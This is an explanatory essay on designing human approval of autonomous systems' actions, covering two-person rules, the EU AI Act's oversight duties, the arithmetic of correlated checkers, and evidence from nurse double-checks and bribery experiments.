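# Designing human-in-the-loop decision support for high-stakes autonomous systems

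## Why critical decisions are expected to pass through several people

Decision support is information, advice or procedure that helps people make a decision they remain responsible for. An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. In human-in-the-loop decision support, a person must approve what the system proposes before the system acts, and the support helps that person judge the proposal. Hospitals, banks, armed forces and operators of hazardous plants required several people to take part in their most serious decisions long before they had such systems. Their reasons are still relevant to how approvals should be designed today.

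### The two-person rule

The United States applies a two-person rule to its nuclear weapons, as in the launch procedure for the Minuteman missile. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the sequence at the Delta One control centre began with an order that only the President could give. An alarm alerted the two officers on duty, a coded message came over the speaker, and both officers had to agree that the message was authentic. The launch keys were kept in a safe. According to a National Park Service history of the crews, each officer had a separate padlock on it, so neither could get the keys alone.

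Each officer then put one key into a console. The commander read out the code, the deputy checked it and repeated it character by character, and the two turned their keys at the same time. The switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. Even then, the missiles would not launch until a second "vote" arrived from another control centre or an airborne command post. The crew's part took less than five minutes.

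The padlocks and the distance between the switches stop one officer from acting alone, and the read-back catches misheard characters. The outside vote guards against both officers in one centre being wrong or conspiring. Air Force Global Strike Command explains that one crew cannot launch by itself, but several crews together can override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch. Most approval rules guard only against wrong actions, but this one also guards against false stops, in which reviewers block a sound proposal.

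Under the two-person rule, someone counts as the second person only if they could recognise a mistake in the task. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear weapon safety, states that the rule is meant to prevent and detect an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" by a lone individual. Each member of the team must therefore know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. Each must also be certified as personally reliable, have completed the training and have been assigned to the job. Anyone who sees a wrong step must stop it at once and report it.

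Under the rule, the officers check only that the order is genuine, a limit that designers of other systems tend to overlook. Nobody in the control centre checks whether the order is wise, and the President needs nobody's agreement to give it. The Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a major in training for missile duty, after he asked how a crew member could know that a launch order came from a sane President.

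### Consulting, verifying and hearing reasons

Hering was asking for something the two-person rule does not provide. A second person may verify a decision by looking for error or misuse, consult by adding knowledge the decider lacks, or hear a justification, which obliges the decider to give reasons. Organisations have long-established and quite different practices for each of these.

In a hospital case conference, a surgeon, a radiologist, a pathologist and an oncologist may discuss a patient with cancer before the treating doctor settles on a plan. Each has seen evidence that the others have not, or can interpret it better. The conference is useful to the extent that its members know different things and speak while the plan can still change.

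Banks verify payments through maker-checker approval, in which one employee, the maker, enters a payment and another, the checker, must confirm it before any money moves. This is an example of separation of duties, a principle of internal control under which a firm divides a process so that no one person can both commit a fraud and conceal it. For instance, an employee who receives customers' cheques should not also approve writing off bad debts, because that employee could steal a cheque and cancel the debt it was meant to pay. Accountants usually try to assign four tasks to different people: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording what happened and reconciling the records. Cloud providers now sell a software version, in which a customer names a team of approvers and sets a quorum, the number who must agree before an operation such as opening a backup vault can go ahead.

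Before testing a drug on volunteers, a scientist has to explain to a research ethics board why the risk to the volunteers is acceptable, and the board can refuse or demand changes. Its members don't need to know more about the drug than the scientist does. Having to write the reasons down exposes gaps in them and leaves a record that others can dispute later.

These functions require people to receive information and respond in different orders. People who are consulted should see everything and speak early. People who verify do better to reach their own answer before hearing anyone else's, which makes theirs an independent check. If they have already heard something that may steer them, theirs is a primed check. People who hear a justification must first know the decider's answer, since that is what is being justified. The common approval screen, with a proposal, an explanation and a button,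 combines these functions. The explanation primes the verifier, and a reviewer with extra knowledge has nowhere to enter it. Designers should decide which function each reviewer will perform before deciding what that reviewer sees.

### Four reasons for involving several people

The most familiar reason is that a second person may notice an error. People misread and forget, and machines fail in their own ways. A second person helps only to the extent that they do not make the same mistake as the first, and in practice mandated double checks often miss the errors they were introduced to catch.

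A checker who is there to catch slips can come from the same team, but one who is there to prevent fraud or sabotage should come from another team or organisation, so that they are harder to recruit into it. Rules against such abuse tend to follow a single shocking case. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Within days many aviation authorities and airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times. By 2017 German airlines had dropped the procedure.

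Some decisions need several people because reasonable people weigh the outcomes differently. Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* summarises a 2023 panel on military AI at which Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teams, gave the example of a commander who may have to choose between the safety of the troops and the success of the mission. Van Diggelen argued that a machine can estimate both but should leave the trade-off to people. Adding reviewers prevents one person's weighting from being mistaken for a technical result. More reviewers might also correct a misread dial, but they do not make a trade-off like this more accurate, because there is no agreed answer. Disagreement among reviewers about the trade-off is therefore legitimate, and a designer who counts it as reviewer error will train people to hide it.

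Legitimacy depends on whether the people affected by a decision accept it. They may accept an unwelcome decision more readily if someone with the power to change it has considered their case. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, gives an example of the opposite. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students fared worst. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it could not change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements.

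This is the easiest of the four reasons to satisfy in appearance only, because a panel without authority looks much like one with it. The EDPS warns against adding a person merely to deflect accountability for what a system does. Having several people sign off can even make matters worse if it leaves unclear who is answerable for the result.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

How much these people can do depends on their role in relation to the system. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) distinguish three such roles. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action until a person approves it. They consider this suitable for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a spacecraft's trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person receives status updates,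 gives guidance and can intervene. This suits work in which people cannot decide fast enough or need not approve every step. With a human out of the loop, the system observes and acts independently, though it may receive some initial guidance. This suits situations such as those where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

The practical difference is that if the reviewer does nothing, whether asleep, distracted or cut off, a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop carries on. Waiting is the better default when an action is hard to undo, but carrying on is better when delay itself causes the harm.

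A related distinction is between systems that advise and systems that act. At the panel that Woodcock reports, Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, based this distinction on the system's connection to the physical world. Software embedded in a weapon can carry out its own decision to use force, whether or not its operators have given a person a role, while advisory software needs a human to turn its output into an action. Somebody can therefore later remove the human approval step from a system that acts, perhaps by changing a setting, but removing the human from an advisory system means building a new system.

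Even so, a system that only advises may in effect decide because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell markedly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. The EDPS also describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the rating.

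Some scholars call this quasi-automation. The EDPS concludes from it that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should supervise the system as though it were operating autonomously. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't define heavy reliance. An organisation can find out whether its staff's reliance is heavy only by looking at what they do when the system is wrong.

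The kind of advice also matters. Gregor Pavlin, an industrial scientist on the same military panel, distinguished systems that describe a situation, such as software that picks out objects in satellite images, from systems that suggest what to do about it. People still have to interpret a description and choose a response, and any of them may notice that the description is wrong. When a system suggests the response itself, most of that work is already done, so far fewer people have a chance to catch a mistake before someone acts on it.

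### Slow reviewers and fast systems

The missile crews could complete their checks in five minutes because others had already made the decision. They handled one kind of order, with a fixed format and response, and were trained and evaluated once or twice a month. Reviewers of an autonomous system may face a stream of varied proposals that each need some thought.

The number of reviewers an organisation must have at work at any moment is the number of proposals per minute, multiplied by the minutes each review takes and the number of people who review each proposal. If a system makes one proposal a minute, a proper review takes five minutes and the rules call for two reviewers, the organisation needs ten people reviewing without a break. If the system's output doubles, which may cost its operator very little, the organisation needs twenty, unless it sends fewer proposals to people, lets them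 spend less time on each, or slows the system to the pace of its reviewers. Anyone designing group review has to choose among these options, and if nobody does, reviews will probably get shorter.

Shorter reviews are less thorough, and they also change what reviewers can do. Klonowska pointed out that a person with one hour to consider a system's output will interact with it differently from a person with five. Van Diggelen added that explanations, which ought to help, can use up the time available for judging them. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked whether the laws of war, by calling for human judgment, in effect limit how fast the machines may operate.

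Slowing the system also has drawbacks. The EDPS quotes a warning by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that combining people and machines can produce the worst of both, with "human slowness" blocking the algorithm's speed and human bias undermining its consistency. Sometimes waiting for approval would defeat the system's purpose. Hobbs and Li describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, which takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system, which uses no machine learning, had been credited with saving 13 pilots by 2023. Its designers ranked its priorities beforehand (first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions) and made it wait until after a human pilot would have reacted. Because people had worked out these decisions over decades of research, nobody needed to deliberate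 in the final seconds. This approach works for a narrow class of decisions, in which engineers can specify the danger in advance and the response hardly varies.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies its main human oversight requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, migration and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so it does not apply to missile crews or targeting software.

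The European Commission's *Article 14* (official online edition, wording as of 27 July 2026) requires providers, the companies that supply a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to halt the system in a safe state, one it can enter and hold without causing harm while people decide.

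Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. This requirement is weaker than it may look, because a provider could plausibly meet it with a warning and a training module, even if the people who complete the module don't catch any more of the system's mistakes.

For most high-risk systems, the law does not specify how many people must take part, and one may be enough. Article 14(5) makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, which are outside the high-risk category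 according to Statewatch's *Annex I*. Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bases the rule on the serious consequences of an incorrect match. Under the recital, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system.

Both people know the machine's conclusion because they are verifying it. "Separately" most naturally means that each must check it personally, but nothing in the paragraph expressly prevents the second person from learning the first person's answer beforehand. A deployer could therefore comply with two checks that are both primed by earlier answers, and would have to go beyond the text to make the checks independent.

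The two-person requirement also has an exemption for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The European Commission gives searching broadcasters' archives for the faces and voices of public figures as an example of high-risk remote identification. As the text is written, an archive would need two people to confirm a match, while a police force might need only one.

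None of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Remote biometric identification is listed in point 1(a) of Annex III, so its duties, including the two-person requirement, begin on 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas also lists biometrics under the December 2027 date in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

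If a system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private company that starts using a face recognition system in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without a second verifier as long as the design does not change significantly.

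The legislators attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national authorities that are to enforce the rules. In December 2025 the Spanish AI regulator, AESIA (2025), noted that the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still under development. Even a finished standard may not settle how to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the choice inspectors will face between checklists and experiments with real overseers. Checklists are cheap but may not show whether oversight works. Experiments in the many settings where overseers work would show more, but at an expense that few regulators or companies have yet had to bear.

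## How much a second checker adds

Two-person rules for missile launches, bank payments and face recognition are based on the assumption that a second person will catch much of what the first misses. A designer can estimate this benefit with simple probability. The benefit depends mainly on whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes and whether each works as hard as they would alone.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

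In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how the accuracy of a jury depends on its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which a group decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that every member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently, so knowing one person's result does not help to predict another's. If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as an odd-numbered group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

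Suppose three judges are each independently right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such judges, the majority would be right 94.2% of the time. The effect reverses if the judges are worse than chance. With three who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

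Independence is hard to achieve, even when people can't influence one another. Voters in a secret ballot may still have read the same misleading report, learned the same method or worked in the same noisy room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these shared influences common causes, and they usually lead people to be right or wrong together.

Suppose 80% of cases are straightforward and each judge gets 90% of those right, while the other 20% are misleading and each judge gets only 40% of those right. Each judge is right 80% of the time overall. If the judges decide independently within each kind of case, a majority of three is right 84.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% if each judge had an 80% chance of being right on every case. A majority of five is right 85.7% of the time, but adding more judges after that makes the group less accurate. A very large group gets almost every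 straightforward case right and almost every misleading case wrong, so its accuracy falls back to about 80%, the same as one judge's.

One reviewer can usually stop an autonomous system's proposal if it is obviously dangerous. A second reviewer is there to catch dangerous proposals that look sound, but these may mislead both reviewers.

### Two checkers who can each block an action

Under a two-person rule, either checker can block an action, so a dangerous action gets through only if both miss it. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that the reviewer stops. Suppose each checker misses 20% of the dangerous actions a system proposes, for a catch rate of 80%. If their misses are independent, 4% of the dangerous actions (0.2 × 0.2) get past both checkers, and their joint catch rate is 96%.

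The correlation between their misses, r, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same actions. If each checker misses a share q of dangerous actions, the share that both miss is:

q² + r·q(1 − q)

The term q² is the joint miss rate, or how often both checkers would miss the same action, if their misses were independent. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, then q(1 − q) is the variance of one checker's results. Multiplying it by r gives the covariance, which is how much more often both miss than they would if independent. With q at 20% and r at 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The second checker therefore cuts misses from 20% to 12% instead of to 4%, which is half the benefit. When the first checker misses a dangerous action, the second also misses it 60% of the time.

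The second checker also adds false stops. Suppose either checker can block an action, each wrongly blocks 5% of sound actions, and they err independently. Both then approve a sound action 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so together they wrongly block 9.75% of sound actions, up from 5% with one checker. The table compares this blocking rule with some alternatives.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Sound actions blocked |
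|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 5% |
| Two independent checkers, either can block | 4% | 9.75% |
| Two checkers with r = 0.5 for both kinds of error, either can block | 12% | 7.4% |
| Two independent checkers, both must object to block | 36% | 0.25% |
| Three independent checkers, majority decides | 10.4% | 0.7% |

How much the false stops matter depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If ten proposals in 1,000 are dangerous, one checker lets two of them through and blocks about 50 sound ones. Adding a second, independent checker means only 0.4 dangerous proposals get through on average, but about 97 sound ones are blocked. That is roughly 29 more false stops for each additional dangerous action caught. An organisation would accept this trade-off for missile launches, but probably not for small refunds.

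All these figures assume that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone. One careful checker misses about 20% of dangerous actions. If both people in a pair relax because the other is there, and their misses remain independent, the pair does no better than one careful checker once each misses about 45%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 20%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the benefit disappears once each misses about 31%.

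### Sagan's warning about redundancy

Engineers have long multiplied failure rates in the same way. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the practice to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. If a part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, two independent parts have a one in 100 million chance of both failing. Laboratory tests can't demonstrate rates that low, so engineers and regulators came to rely on the calculation.

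In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, although it needed only one to stay in the air. The engines restarted below the cloud. The industry had thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight because its guidance computer and an identical backup both received a number too large for their software and shut down within milliseconds of each other. Downer also notes that some part of the system has to decide which component to trust, and that this part often has no backup. In an approval system, that part is the software that delivers proposals to the checkers and counts their answers.

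The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this kind of argument to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that more guards could make the sites less secure through common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation.

A common-mode failure disables every component at once. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints passages in which Sagan uses aircraft engines to explain how extra components can cause such a failure. An extra engine helps if another stops, but it may also catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing, far higher than any real engine's, and the aircraft can fly on one, it crashes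 10% of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Boeing chose two engines for its 777 after a similar analysis.

Each added guard might be an insider working for the attackers, and each added approver poses the same risk. If any two people from a team of five can release an action, ten different pairs could conspire to release a harmful one. In a team of ten, 45 pairs could. An organisation that enlarges the team so that somebody is always available should therefore consider requiring more approvals for each action.

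In social shirking, people put in less effort because they expect others to make up for it. Psychologists also call this social loafing, and they call the weaker sense of duty behind it diffusion of responsibility. Sagan points out that engineers have rarely considered the problem because machine parts, unlike human checkers, are unaware of their backups.

Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a backup exists. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Managers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold had stiffened both seals. This explanation is open to dispute, since others have blamed pressure to launch on schedule, or a culture in which engineers had come to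 accept known faults. Still, a company might release a less thoroughly tested system because a person will approve its actions.

It can be hard to tell afterwards which of these problems occurred. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because its switches were upside down. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less careful. But the reviewers could also have worked hard and relied on the same faulty information. Holding each reviewer individually responsible would help with shirking, but only giving them separate sources of information would help with a shared mistake.

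Norman adds a problem that Sagan did not list. The most dedicated workers often bypass a safety measure that gets in the way of their job, for instance by propping open a locked door. An approver who shares a password so that work can continue overnight does much the same thing.

### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He agreed that guards affect one another's performance, and added that sites that expand in a hurry may make existing guards work longer hours, check new ones less carefully and hold down pay. But he argued that these problems call for careful design and do not show that extra guards bring no benefit, a claim he noted Sagan had not made.

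Extra guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and guards in a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to its most sensitive tasks. A single traitor, who is a serious threat in a force of five, may make little difference in a force of twenty.

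Bunn then showed how much Sagan's result depended on an assumption about shirking. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are 84% effective together, but six are useless. Bunn instead reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value with each new guard. Combined effectiveness then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. If the reduction is only 5% per new guard, combined effectiveness comes close to 100% and stays there well past fifteen guards.

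No public evidence showed which of these curves was right, so Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already held to test their guards. Bunn wanted independent teams to design the exercises because guards are unlikely to admit to shirking.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Common-mode failure made security worse as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made common-mode failures worse, while overcompensation did no harm alone but made the system more vulnerable to them. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The conference version held the capacity to vet and supervise guards constant while their number rose. The practical conclusion is that an organisation should not add approvers faster than it can vet and supervise them.

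### What happened when nurses double-checked

Real attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to settle the argument, but hospitals give enough doses of medicine for researchers to count the errors. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain doses, especially for children. The most detailed study of this practice is *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021). Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked the doses then compared them with the patients' records to find errors.

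Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses independently checked only 36 of these (1.0%). For 3,296 (92.5%), something the other nurse said primed the checker. For the remaining 231 (6.5%), the check was incomplete or missing. An auditor counting signatures would probably have found excellent compliance, even though almost none of the checks were independent.

The researchers compared errors using odds ratios, where 1 means that checked and unchecked doses had the same odds of an error and a lower figure means that checked doses had lower odds. The odds ratio for the mandatory checks was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The checks were not significantly associated with errors or with their potential severity. This does not prove that the checks were useless, because the interval includes both a reduction in the odds of about a third and an increase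 of about a fifth. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about whether independent checking works.

Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses double-checked 416 of them. Errors were less likely in the 416, with an odds ratio of 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95), and potentially less severe, with an odds ratio of 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99). Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 double-checked doses.

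This study was observational, so it can't establish that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones don't. Nurses and hospital policy determined which doses got a check, and the doses nurses chose to check may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, nurses were more likely to make an optional check when they were not multitasking, and they may make fewer errors then anyway, which would make the checks look more effective than they were. They were also more likely to check injections and other non-oral medicines, which may be easier to get wrong, and that would make the checks look less effective. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not for those they haven't, such as how worried a nurse felt about a particular dose. To isolate the effect of checking, they would have to assign doses to single or double checks at random.

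*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how misleading such associations can be. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. Yet units that made no such checks did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. If checking more drugs explained the difference, the units with no checks should have done worst. Perhaps units that had more errors, or were more honest about them, had responded by concentrating their checks on high-alert drugs.

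Other studies have not settled the question. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies, including three randomised trials, one of them in a simulated setting. They rated only three studies as good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether patients came to less harm, and only three reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that two checks were better than one. High-hazard industries seem to have a similar problem. Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that people there trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence.

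In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double-check could still have caught, but double-checking caught none of them. In 14 cases, nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it, so a rule requiring them to check every step would not have caught those errors. Checkers would probably do better on a quiet ward, since emergencies are among the hardest conditions for checking.

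### Why nurses skip or dilute checks

Nurses have understandable reasons for not double-checking as the policy intends. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined what affects compliance. In a British survey of 48 nurses, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named staff shortages and heavy workloads, and 65% named the lack of an available second nurse. In an Australian study, newly qualified nurses double-checked 97% of medicines in the medication room, where colleagues were already present, but only 80% at the bedside, where a check meant an extra step.

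Relationships between colleagues also affect checking. Junior nurses are reluctant to challenge senior ones, and nurses check less when they trust the person they are working with. Trust may be a reasonable guide to how often a colleague makes mistakes, but it weakens the check on the mistakes a good colleague does make.

Some of the most useful steps are the ones nurses skip most often. At a British children's hospital, observers watched 15 steps in giving medicines. Nurses double-checked 11 of the steps more than 90% of the time, but independently recalculated the dose less than a third of the time. Recalculating a dose takes much more work than glancing at a label someone else has just read. Some hospitals had also never made clear what "independent" meant.

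Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record checks all appeared to improve compliance, but Zhao and colleagues found the evaluations limited and inconsistent. They recommend defining an independent check in the policy, requiring it mainly for high-risk situations and providing the staff and space to do it. If an independent check takes six minutes and nurses don't have that time, they will keep making primed checks even when the policy requires independent ones.

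### Sharing responsibility for watching a machine

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to work alone or in pairs, which separates the effect of sharing a task from other differences between wards. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants monitored and cross-checked an automated process, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. People in pairs who expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. As a result, these pairs together did no better than one person.

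Other pairs expected to receive feedback on their individual performance afterwards. Each member monitored about as well as someone working alone, and together the pair did better than one person. So adding a second person does not inevitably lead to shirking. An organisation that already logs each reviewer's answers can tell reviewers how they did with little extra work.

In those experiments both partners watched at the same time, but approvals often pass from one person to the next. It may then matter whether the second person can see the first one's answer. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested this with simulated mammograms. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten, while ignoring the similar letter F. They worked either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors.

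When the second inspectors could not see the first ones' marks, neither group reduced their effort. People working alone found about 40% of the targets, while pairs found about 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two people working independently. Pairs also made more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner. Cymek had prepared the marks, which were all correct for the first three quarters of the images and then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Pairs still found about 67% of the targets in the last quarter, so seeing the earlier marks seems to have done little harm overall.

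This result is evidence against the view that primed checks are worthless, but the experiment tested only part of the problem. The marks were never wrong, so second inspectors could not have accepted a false one. A reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a dangerous action faces a different temptation, to go along with the approval, because stopping the action means contradicting the colleague.

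Earlier work suggests that the effect depends on workload and on how good the partner seems. Cymek reports that people checking chemicals while also doing other tasks made much less effort when they could see the results of a highly reliable first inspector, but did not slacken when those results were hidden. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both cases. In a study of document checking, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a poor one. The second check may therefore be weakest when the first is usually right, which is also how a good autonomous system would appear to its reviewers.

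### Two officials and one bribe

Organisations also use two people to prevent corruption, an approach often called the four-eyes principle. In these cases, one or both people may want the wrong result, unlike pairs who only loaf. The approach's success depends on whether the second person is willing to object.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reports an experiment with 192 participants. A participant playing a client could offer a bribe to an official, who could reject it, keep it and do nothing in return, or keep it and deliver a favour. The favour benefited the client but cost outsiders more than the client and official gained together. In some groups one official decided alone. In others two decided jointly, and each had a veto because the honest choice was imposed if they still disagreed after a second try and a minute of online chat.

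With a single official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed to only about 6% of deals. Instead, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to share it. Schikora attributes this to the pairs being better at seeing that returning favours would bring them more bribes in later rounds. In their messages, arguments about profit crowded out concern for the people harmed.

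A similar experiment, *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015), also found more corruption in groups than among individuals in both China and Germany, except among German women, who were less corrupt in groups. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put two people on the briber's side instead in *Do two bribe less than one?*. The second person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

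These games were played for small sums, and in Schikora's the officials kept the same partner for ten rounds and faced no risk of investigation, so the results do not show that banks should abandon maker-checker approval. But they suggest that a veto offers little protection if the people who hold it can discuss the decision first, share the gains and expect to work together again. Having officials decide without talking to each other, and changing the pairs often, would remove much of the opportunity to collude.

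### Keeping the checks independent

An organisation can estimate the correlation r between its own checkers from cases where it knows the right answer. If each checker misses a share q of the errors and both miss a share m, then r is (m − q²) divided by q(1 − q). Two checkers who each miss 20% and jointly miss 12% have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is high, adding a third person with the same habits will help less than making the existing two more independent.

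The simplest way to do this is to hide the first answer until the second checker has recorded one. In a bank, the checker could enter the amount and account number from the original invoice without seeing what the maker typed, and the software could compare the two. A second nurse could work out a dose from the prescription before looking at the syringe. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI likewise judge separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. The checkers can still talk once both answers are recorded. Hiding answers takes longer, because the second person must repeat the work, and it may cause more false stops. In a study of mammogram screening that Cymek cites, readers who couldn't see the first radiologist's result detected slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms.

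Hiding each reviewer's answer from the other helps little if both rely on the same faulty information. If both read the autonomous system's own summary of its proposal, both will miss anything the summary leaves out. One of them should therefore see the original records or readings from another sensor. The designer also has to trace these sources to their origins, because two databases that copy their figures from the same sensor are not independent. Systems that seem separate can still fail together. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems with separate pumps and differently designed power sources, but when an engine exploded in 1989, shrapnel cut all three, according to Downer.

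Checkers with different training are less likely to share a blind spot. An engineer and a doctor reviewing a change to an infusion pump would probably worry about different things. A less accurate second checker may even be the better choice if they are more independent. If the first checker misses 20% of dangerous actions, adding a second who also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, lowers the joint miss rate to 12%. Adding one who misses 30%, but independently, lowers it to 6%. However, a checker who knows too little about the work may block many sound actions or defer to the expert.

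The two checkers should not share a line manager either, at least for decisions where someone could gain from a wrong approval. A manager who wants the work finished can put pressure on both, and a junior employee may hesitate to block something that the manager or a senior colleague has already approved. The evidence for this measure is less direct than for hiding answers, because it comes mainly from nurses' accounts of challenging their seniors and from auditors' long experience, not from trials that compared different reporting lines. The second checker's manager should also not be judged on how quickly the first checker's team works, or the second checker will face the same pressure.

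## Choosing which actions wait for approval and what reviewers see

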